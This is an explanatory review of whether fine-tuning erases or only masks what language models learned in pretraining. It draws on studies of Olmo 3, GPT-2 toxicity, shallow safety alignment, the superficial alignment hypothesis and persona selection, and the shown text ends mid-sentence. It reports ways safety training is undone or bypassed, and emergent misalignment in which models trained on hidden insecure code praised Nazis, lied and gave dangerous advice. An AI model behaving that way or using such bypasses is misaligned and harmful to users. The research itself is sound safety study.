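# Does fine-tuning remove what a language model learned in pretraining, or only mask it?

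## Training stages, dispositions, and what removal and masking would each predict

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers build a chat assistant from one in two broad phases. They first train it on an enormous amount of general text, then train it on far less material to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In this second phase, loosely called fine-tuning, developers also try to correct unwanted tendencies the network picked up from the general text, such as flattering the user or repeating a prejudice.

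Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning erases those tendencies from the network or only stops them from showing. The difference matters in practice because many companies train finished models again for their own purposes. A hidden tendency could come back after this further training, while an erased one should not.

### How developers make an assistant

Unlike most leading companies, the Allen Institute for AI publishes the details of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage in the making of the Olmo 3 models, and the institute has released the data and the intermediate versions of the models. The figures that follow are for the "Think" version of the smaller model, which has 7 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts.

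Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The network receives text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each next token. After every batch, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Olmo 3's pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Midtraining continues next-token prediction on selected data. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 billion more that included long documents. The resulting base model continues any text in the same manner, but doesn't yet have a settled way of behaving towards a user.

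Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to users' requests. Olmo 3 trained on 45.4 billion tokens of these examples. Next comes preference training, which for Olmo 3 used direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It measures both against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, which discourages the model from drifting far. Olmo 3 used 150,000 such pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This stage used 104,869 prompts and ran for 1,400 updates.

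Supervised fine-tuning used under 1% as many tokens as the base model had already seen. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports an even larger gap for a second open model, which was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in midtraining and 37.5 billion in post-training. The later stages also change the weights in smaller steps. The learning rate, a setting that scales each update, peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in Olmo 3's pretraining and at 8 × 10⁻⁸ in its preference training.

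A training stage's token count is a poor guide to its effect. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total, and raised Olmo 3's average on a set of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. Preference training on 260,000 pairs raised the score of the "Instruct" version, which answers directly, from 6.7% to 23.5% on problems from a hard school mathematics contest. Part of the dispute is whether such gains come from new abilities or from ones the base model already had.

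The training stages have also become less distinct. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. A recent base model has therefore already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, and a behaviour it shares with the finished assistant may not have come from the general web.

### Knowledge, capability and disposition

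Suppose a company uses a language model to assign staff to tasks. The model's knowledge includes facts, such as which certificate a crane operator needs. Its capability is being able to work out which assignment gets the most done. Its disposition is what it tends to do when assigning staff. For example, it may keep passing over older workers for demanding jobs, even though it can find the better assignment. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the biased staffing system and uses the word "propensity" for disposition. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, likewise separates the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them.

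Capabilities and dispositions are also modelled with different formulas. In standard test theory, the probability that a model succeeds at a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's capability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More capability never lowers this probability. For a disposition, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), leaving aside a scaling factor, so success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. One of their examples offers a choice between a sure $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless.

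A disposition can't drop to zero the way a capability can, because a model faced with a choice always behaves in some way. Removing a disposition therefore has to mean leaving the model as it would be if it had never acquired the tendency, and checking that requires a second model for comparison.

The disappearance of a behaviour is also weak evidence that fine-tuning removed it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a given occasion. For example, a base model may fail a test of reasoning about other people's false beliefs because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns the higher probability to the right completion. The same caution seems right for dispositions, because a model that doesn't show a behaviour on a thousand test prompts may still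 show it on other prompts or after more training.

### Four things fine-tuning could do to a disposition

Training a neural network on new data can badly damage what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Old and new learning share the same weights, and each update fits only the current training data, so nothing protects an old skill unless the data still includes examples of it. If every such loss were an erasure, removal would look like the normal result of training on something else. But a low score at one moment is also compatible with spurious forgetting, in which the knowledge survives and the model has only lost access to it.

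Fine-tuning could affect a disposition, such as a base model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes, in four ways. It may remove the tendency, so that the model regains it no faster than a comparable model that never had it would learn it. It may mask the tendency, so that the model no longer agrees with mistakes, but the basis of the behaviour survives in the network and a small change brings it back. It may shift the tendency to a new stable level, say from agreeing 60 times in 100 to agreeing 20 times, and the rate then stays near 20 whatever unrelated training follows. Or the model may still be able to play a character that agrees with mistakes, fully intact among several others, and fine-tuning may have changed only which character appears by default.

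Four kinds of test can help distinguish removal from masking. Researchers can look for traces of the behaviour inside the network, measure how fast the model relearns it, train the model on something unrelated and see whether the behaviour returns, or change an earlier stage of training.

| Outcome | Traces inside the network | Speed of relearning | Unrelated further training | Rebuilding the base model without the source of the behaviour |
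|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | None beyond those in a comparison model | Same as the comparison model | The behaviour stays away | The finished assistant is no different |
| Masked | Old basis intact, with a later change that blocks it | Much faster | Can wear down the block and bring the behaviour back | The assistant looks the same, but the behaviour no longer comes back easily |
| Shifted to a new stable level | Old basis altered | A modest head start at most | The behaviour stays near its new level | Little change if post-training sets the level; a matching change if post-training only subtracts from it |
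| One of several characters | Old character intact, and active under some prompts | Much faster, with the character's other traits returning too | The behaviour returns if the new data resemble that character's text | The character is missing, and prompts no longer evoke it |

No single column separates all four rows. Masking and the character account both predict fast relearning, so measuring only that could not distinguish them. They differ in what they predict about prompts and about accompanying behaviours. If the flatterer is a character, the right opening lines should elicit it without any training, and its other habits should appear too, whereas a mask over one behaviour gives no reason to expect the others.

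Traces also need careful interpretation. Researchers usually look for them with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity to see whether it carries some piece of information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, warn that it takes thought to decide what can be concluded from the mere presence of information in a network. A leftover trace may have no effect on the model's behaviour. To show that it has one, an experimenter has to disturb the trace and see the behaviour change.

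### The savings test

Speed of relearning is the oldest of the four measures. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied his own memory in the 1880s, found that he relearned forgotten material faster than he had first learned it. Psychologists call the difference "savings". It suits neural networks well because it can detect retained knowledge that no question put to the model would reveal.

In a hypothetical example, a model that never had a behaviour takes 1,000 training steps to acquire it, while a model that had it and lost it in fine-tuning takes 50 to reacquire it. The savings are (1,000 − 50) / 1,000, or 95%, which would point strongly towards masking.

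If the behaviour is easy to learn, a model that never had it might also reach it in 50 steps. Savings would then be zero, and the fast return would not be evidence that anything survived. If the comparison model needs 60 steps, savings are about 17%. A report that an unwanted behaviour came back after a handful of examples is therefore very weak evidence that it survived fine-tuning, until someone has trained a model that never had the behaviour on the same examples.

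The comparison model must also match in everything except the behaviour, which is difficult to arrange. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) shows one way to do this for single facts. Zhou taught a small open model invented facts, such as that the element of a being called Myrorak is zoridium. A control version saw the name Myrorak and the word zoridium just as often, but never together. Both versions were then trained on the same set of other new facts until the taught version had lost most of its lead, and Zhou measured how fast each learned the original fact. Because the taught version still had some lead, Zhou compared each version's gain from its own starting point. Earlier learning saved about 0.7 of an update, or roughly 18% of the nearly four updates needed for a fact new to the model. A third version, which had learned a wrong answer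 to the same question, showed no advantage over the control, so practice at answering the question does not seem to explain the result.

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) combined savings with two other tests on speech-recognition models. The researchers trained a model on German, then switched it abruptly to French. Its next-token accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as on scrambled sound (25.4%). But it relearned German to a fixed standard in 14.3% fewer steps than a model trained only on French. The advantage was 12.8% over a model that had started with English, which is related to German, so a little of the head start may come from early exposure to any related language. Comparisons of internal activity placed the surviving traces in the lowest layers, which process raw sound. Swapping those layers with the French-only model's reduced the gap in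 relearning speed the most, which is evidence that the traces help the model relearn German.

Savings of 14% or 18% don't fit either "removed" or "masked" well. Some of the German survived, so by the strict definition it was not removed. But the model still had to redo about 86% of the learning. Savings come in degrees, and to count as masking they would have to be much closer to the hypothetical 95%. Both experiments also tested a fact or a skill, so they show how to run the test but leave open what the result would be for a disposition.

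### Tracing a behaviour to a stage

The last column of the table, on changing an earlier stage, falls under training-stage attribution, the study of how much each stage of training contributed to a behaviour. Researchers use two kinds of method. In retraining experiments, they change one stage, hold the others fixed, and compare the finished models. With influence estimates, they calculate from the existing model, without retraining, how its behaviour would change if a given training example had counted for slightly more or less.

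Retraining gives more direct evidence, but its cost depends heavily on which stage is repeated. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for the base model and about 9 for post-training on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Many more groups can afford to repeat the last 9 days with different data than the first 47, so experiments that rebuild pretraining tend to use small models.

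The shares of credit that either family assigns to the training stages may not add up to 100%. Suppose a behaviour appears only when pretraining supplies the material and post-training then rewards it. Removing either stage eliminates the behaviour, so each could be given all the credit. A finding that a disposition "comes from" pretraining therefore always depends on what the experimenters held fixed.

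Comparing training stages takes less compute when a model's developers have published its intermediate versions. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three base models, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage of post-training. One branch of OLMo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. These checkpoints can show when a behaviour first appears but not what caused it, since a habit that first appears after supervised fine-tuning may still depend on something from pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues also started OLMo 3's Instruct version from the Think version's supervised checkpoint because it scored better that way, so a trait found in both versions may date from that shared stage.

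## The case that fine-tuning only masks

Many researchers think that fine-tuning leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining in place and changes only how the network uses it. They argue that each update moves the weights only as far as the training examples require. Once a small change has stopped a base model from writing insults, the examples do little to alter the parts of the network that compose insults. Those parts probably also do useful work, such as recognising an insult in a user's message, and methods like DPO penalise drifting far from the starting model. A small addition that blocks the old behaviour requires the least change to the weights, so training should usually produce one.

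Masking would also explain why safety training can wear off when a company fine-tunes an assistant on something harmless, since the new training only has to damage whatever suppresses the old behaviour. Some researchers also expect any further training to move a fine-tuned model back towards its pretraining distribution, a stronger claim known as elasticity. Masking requires only that the model is still capable of the old behaviour.

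### Wrappers in networks that count letters

The clearest demonstration uses networks small enough to examine in detail. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on strings of letters. In pretraining, a network learned to count how often a given letter occurs, in some versions nearly always the letter a. Fine-tuning then taught it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, the researchers deliberately put exactly one more b than a in every string. This created a shortcut, because the network could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

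After fine-tuning with the shortcut, the network did badly when asked to count a's. Yet the researchers could still use probes to read the number of a's from its internal activity. When they deleted the 5 to 15 neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task, the network recovered its ability to count a's and got worse at counting b's. They called the deleted part a wrapper, meaning a small, localised change on top of an ability that still works. Deleting so few neurons is unlikely to teach a network to count, so the ability had almost certainly survived fine-tuning.

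They also ran a version of the savings test, training the networks to count a's again. The control was a network that had learned to count b's in pretraining but had never counted a's. Networks that had often counted b's in pretraining counted a's well again within 100 to 1,000 updates, and those that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000. The control needed about 4,500, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates.

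The abstract describes this as revival after "only a few gradient steps", which is generous. The savings formula gives roughly 78% to 98% for networks familiar with b and about 33% for those that had rarely counted b's. The wrapper showed up most clearly in the second group. So an ability can be intact enough for a few deletions to restore it and still take a lot of training to bring back.

Masking also depended on a low learning rate. The researchers fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate. In a companion experiment, they wrote the counting program directly into a network's weights. Fine-tuning then changed which letters the network attended to only when the learning rate was high and the data offered no shortcut. Real post-training often uses low learning rates too, as with Olmo 3.

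Because letter counting is a toy task, Jain and colleagues also tested models that write short children's stories. They pretrained models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to leave twists out, and then trained them to put twists back in. They compared these models with a control whose pretraining data contained no twists. Before the retraining, two of the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12% of stories, the same rate as the control, so they are the fairest comparison.

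| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | 30 updates | 300 updates | 3,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models were clearly ahead at first, and the control caught up by 3,000 updates. Individual percentages are noisy (another fine-tuned model went from 31% to 88%, then 50%, then 75%), so only the overall pattern is informative. This experiment is still more relevant to an assistant's habits than the one on counting letters, because putting a twist in a story is closer to a disposition.

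In a follow-up on safety training, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built artificial requests that combine a task, such as "design", with a harmless or harmful object, such as a cycle or a bomb. They compared supervised safety training, DPO and unlearning, which is training meant to delete particular knowledge or abilities. All three methods barely changed the weights the researchers examined. The changes mostly steered unsafe requests into the weights' null space, the set of inputs for which those weights produce no output. Requests disguised to get past the safety training produced internal activity closer to that of safe requests, so the model treated them as safe. These results fit the view that safety training adds a filter and leaves the underlying ability intact, though these data were also synthetic.

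### How preference training reduced toxic text in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the same thing in a model trained on ordinary text. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, to write fewer insults and obscenities.

The result depends on how part of a transformer works. As the network processes a token, it carries along a list of numbers, x, that each layer adds to. Within a layer, each neuron i in a block called the MLP has two sets of weights, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The block adds

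Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

to x, where σ is here a function that is close to zero unless its input is positive. A neuron therefore switches on when x lines up with its key, and it then adds its value to x. Some values make particular words more likely. To find the ones that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a probe to tell toxic comments from ordinary ones, which it did with 94% accuracy, and picked the 128 values that pointed most nearly in the probe's direction.

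DPO lowered the model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but it hardly changed the weights. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, where 1 means the same direction, and the toxic value vectors were still there. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in x, the vector passed between layers. This shift, which the researchers called an offset, kept x away from the regions where the toxic neurons switch on. When the researchers strengthened the key vectors of seven toxic neurons, the score went back up to 0.458.

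This comes very close to the definition of masking, because the old machinery was intact and a small change restored the behaviour almost exactly to its original level. The masking was spread across many layers, though, whereas the wrappers in the letter-counting networks sat in a few places in the later part of the network. Lee and colleagues suggested that DPO's penalty on drifting from the original model may cause this spread.

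Later work changed the explanation considerably. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they changed only the toxic neurons, setting them to their activity levels after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by reducing the activity of toxic neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2 and only 3% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

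DPO adjusted neurons throughout the network. Slightly more than half of them then contributed less to toxicity and the rest contributed more, for a net reduction. The useful changes included reducing the activation of neurons that promote toxic text and increasing the activation of neurons that oppose it. Copying all of these changes into the original Llama model lowered its toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.278, close to the DPO-trained model's 0.241.

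So the simple account, in which training bypasses a few bad neurons, is mostly wrong, even for GPT-2. The finding that the old components survive held up, since the values again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training at a low learning rate leaves most weights nearly unchanged whether or not it removes a behaviour, and Yang and colleagues found that tiny changes across the network can add up to a large effect. The reversal with seven neurons is much better evidence because it shows what the surviving parts can still do, though it was shown only in one small, old model.

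### The opening words of a refusal

Safety training also looks shallow when judged by a model's predictions. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, open models from Meta and Google. They gave each version the same 330 harmful requests, each followed by a fixed harmful answer, and recorded its predictions at every point in the answer.

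At each position a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers measured the gap between two such sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σₜ p(t) log[p(t) / q(t)],

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the safety-trained and base versions give to token t. D is zero when the versions agree completely and grows as they diverge. It was high over the first few tokens of the answer and much lower after that. Safety training had mostly changed how a reply starts.

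Even without safety training, the Llama and Gemma base models could continue a refusal when given its opening words. They gave harmful replies to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests, but when the researchers began the replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%. In ordinary text, the opening of a refusal is commonly followed by more refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect by making that opening more likely.

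Qi and colleagues traced the pattern to the training examples. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse, so supervised fine-tuning gives a model little training in how to continue once a harmful reply has begun. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the middle of a harmful reply, so training hardly ever corrects one. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a related explanation, in which the training signal is strong at early positions and weakens along the reply, leaving later tokens close to what the base model would produce.

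If the examples are the cause, other examples or methods should give a different result, and newer work has found that they do. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged version of preference training that lowered the probability of unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard DPO did, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, also produced a large divergence from the base model that lasted through the reply. Shallow safety training therefore results from particular methods, and other kinds of fine-tuning can avoid it.

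Safety training that affects more of a reply doesn't necessarily remove what the model learned in pretraining. A mask could cover every token as easily as the first five, and KL divergence measures only how much the outputs differ. A model can also produce harmful outputs despite internal signs that they are harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that these signs can appear while the model is writing a harmful reply and become clearer as it continues.

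### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The broadest version of the masking view covers everything an assistant can do. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named it the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, or making the model an assistant, teaches it which format to use with users.

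If fine-tuning mostly draws on what a model learned in pretraining, a few good examples should be enough to make it a useful assistant. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time.

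Training on a thousand examples can teach a model to answer like an assistant without making it as cautious as one. The training set included 13 examples of wholly or partly declining a harmful request. The finished model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. Even this modest success may not carry over to other models. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested the same approach on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, and the model's rate of unsafe replies rose from 66% to 84%.

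Human preference was also a poor test of the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o was asked to choose the better answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time, apparently because it was judging style.

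Across several tasks, the researchers found that formatting mistakes nearly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data, following a power law. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar split in a model with 1 billion parameters, where minimal supervised fine-tuning taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

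Part of this disagreement was about words, since nobody had defined how little learning counts as superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* supplies a measure. Take a task T, such as school mathematics, and a target score δ. The task's complexity, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches the target:

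C(T_δ | θ) = min{length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ}

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or adjustments to the weights, and all of these count toward its length. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model makes this length small for many hard tasks. Nobody can compute the exact minimum, so the published numbers are upper limits, given by the lengths of the shortest programs the researchers found.

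A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's score on the mathematics test to 72.2%. Without adaptation, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Another program, of about 500 bytes, raised the smaller Olmo 3's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. These programs are far too short to teach a model arithmetic or French, so the ability must have been in the base model already.

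The researchers also compared the smaller Olmo 3 at different points in its training. With random weights, their best result in mathematics was 1.1%. After pretraining it was 67.6%, but getting there took a program of about 625 kilobytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 1 kilobyte made little difference. On this account, post-training shortens the program needed to reach an ability that pretraining had already put within reach.

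That is good evidence for a large part of the hypothesis. The definition also partly addresses the argument from Raghavendra and colleagues, because a modest score can need very little information even when a top score needs a lot. But post-training did more than reduce program length. In SmolLM3, another open model, it raised the best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, which suggests some real learning. The post-training data also included the training sets for both the mathematics and the instruction-following tests, so part of the fall in program length may reflect practice on those tests.

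### How much fits in the last layer

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the superficial part of fine-tuning from the rest. They froze every layer of the Llama-2 base models except the last, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They then trained this last layer to match the predictions of the fine-tuned assistant. Because the layers beneath it are still those of the base model, this training can only mask what they learned.

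The 7-billion-parameter base model gave unsafe replies to 66% of harmful requests, but with the mask it gave none, the same as the assistant. The mask also eliminated toxic text. It recovered only part of the assistant's gains in knowledge and reasoning, averaging 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on a test of truthful answers across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. In one example, the masked model set out a shopping problem in the same neat steps as the assistant, but added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894. The assistant got the correct total, $694.

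These results show that a mask could produce the assistant's safe behaviour, but they can't show that the actual assistant works that way, because its training could change every layer. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* also disputes the definition, because knowledge can be easy to reach without being readable from the last layer. In that paper, training only the last layer gave neither short programs nor high scores.

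Experiments on how models judge texts suggest that real fine-tuning goes deeper. *Represented but misread* tests whether models can tell human writing from AI writing. Probes could separate the two well, but the models used that information poorly in their own answers, and post-training made those answers worse on average. To locate the change, the study joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. In the two model families with checkpoints from every stage, the responsible weights were in the early layers. The information about the text was mostly still there, but post-training had changed how the model turned it into an answer, starting well before the last layer.

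This supports the masking view's claim that old knowledge survives, but it counts against the idea that fine-tuning adds something separate that can be removed. It also fits a finding cited in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) that removing a small set of weights can weaken a model's safety, but protecting those weights during further fine-tuning doesn't keep the model safe.

### From surviving capability to surviving disposition

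Most of these experiments show that a model can still do something, which is little evidence about whether it still tends to do it. For example, a model that can write flattery on request may have lost its tendency to flatter, and an assistant needs to be able to recognise and discuss flattery anyway.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that models with similar capabilities can differ in their propensities, and that these differences affect how well the models perform.

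Fine-tuning also seems to affect knowledge and behaviour differently inside the model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a model's internal state to find where it holds facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of these locations were almost the same for the base model and the assistant, with correlations of 0.98 or higher. The direction in the network's activity that separates true statements from false ones was also very similar. But the direction linked to refusing harmful requests differed, and the base model's version had limited effect in the assistant. Post-training strengthens refusal, so this result doesn't show what happens to a tendency that post-training suppresses, but it is a good reason not to assume that dispositions survive just because facts do.

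Stronger evidence for masking comes from GPT-2. When Lee and colleagues strengthened seven neurons, the model produced toxic text at its old rate in response to the same prompts, without any new training on toxic examples. This looks like the return of a disposition, not just the ability to write toxic text on request. But it is hard to generalise from one behaviour in a 2019 model that never went through the full process of becoming an assistant, or the midtraining that now comes before it.

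A more basic objection is that the idea of a mask over an original model is misleading. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and produces a different model, with no neutral core underneath. The point about neutrality is fair, since pretraining data carry biases. But masking doesn't require a neutral core or a separate set of weights. In the letter-counting networks, the wrapper was part of the same network as the ability it covered, and deleting the wrapper still brought the ability back.

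The masking view most needs a savings test for dispositions, and some researchers have started to use learning speed as one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests whether a model picks up a behaviour unusually fast, which would suggest that the behaviour was already there. The test is reliable only if the researchers choose carefully what fraction of the weights to train.

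One test of whether suppressed behaviour re-emerges went against the masking view. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites the GPT-2 result as a reason to expect that post-training suppresses bad behaviour without removing it. The researchers then trained post-trained assistants further on harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. If post-training had left only an easily undone mask, misaligned behaviour should have risen back towards its earlier level, but it generally stayed where post-training had left it. This doesn't prove removal, since a more robust mask could have survived the same training, but it shows that suppressed behaviour doesn't always return when a model is trained on something else.

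## The case that fine-tuning selects among characters learned in pretraining

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of authors and speakers, including doctors, forum bullies and fictional villains. To predict this text, a base model has to learn what each of them is likely to say next. Some researchers think that post-training makes one such character, a helpful assistant, the default. They think the others stay intact, and that a suitable prompt or a little more training can make the model write as one of them.

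### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out this view in detail. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, and they claim no originality for the idea. In their account, pretraining gives a model a range of hypotheses about who is speaking when "the Assistant" speaks, and each post-training example is evidence for or against them. As a formula, this is Bayes' rule. If answer y follows request x in the training data, then for each character c

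P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

where P(c) is the character's probability beforehand and P(y | x, c) is the chance that this character would give that answer.

In a made-up example, the Assistant is a competent professional with probability 99% and a saboteur with probability 1%. The professional leaves a security hole in 1% of programs and the saboteur in 50%. Training on one faulty program raises the saboteur's probability to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Saboteurs also lie and make threats, so those behaviours become more likely too, even though neither program contained lies or threats. Real models need far more than two examples, and Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning strictly as this kind of updating goes too far.

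Their claim is mostly about dispositions. They accept that post-training can teach new capabilities, such as the syntax for using Anthropic's software tools, which no character in the pretraining text knew. They also don't expect the Assistant to be the same in every context.

Some of their evidence comes from how post-trained models behave outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a code notebook, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. But post-training can change more than which character answers the user. It can also affect what the model writes as the user. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin flip, in which heads meant a probability exercise and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. It wrote "heads"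 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of this test, its base model usually split about evenly.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned finished assistants, including GPT-4o, on answers to coding requests, where each answer contained an undisclosed security hole that the user hadn't asked for. The models then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends this finding, known as emergent misalignment.

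Two controls help explain this result. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when users had asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause broad misalignment. On the persona view, giving a teacher a faulty example is helpful, while hiding faulty code in a customer's program is what a malicious person would do.

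In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the training on four models, using the original data. Another model scored the four models' answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning how well the answers fit human values.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
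| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two Qwen models also became much less coherent after either kind of training, so general damage probably explains part of their drop. The GPT results are easier to interpret. A misaligned model can still give mostly normal answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice on the same subjects.

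Explanations made after a result is known deserve some suspicion. One commenter on the forum version of *the persona selection model* argued that it would have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not evil, so a model that stayed friendly after training on such code would also have seemed to confirm the theory. A reply defending the post pointed out that the training data look worse than careless. It estimated that about a sixth of the examples include an unrequested command that lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file.

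The formula supports the reply on the direction of the change. Saboteurs gain probability if they are more likely than the average character to write such code, even if they are rare. But the formula doesn't give the size of the change in a real network, and the commenter was right that predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence.

### Features for villains and sarcasm

If fine-tuning brings forward a character from pretraining, the network should contain some trace of that character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for one in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared the features' activity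 before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice.

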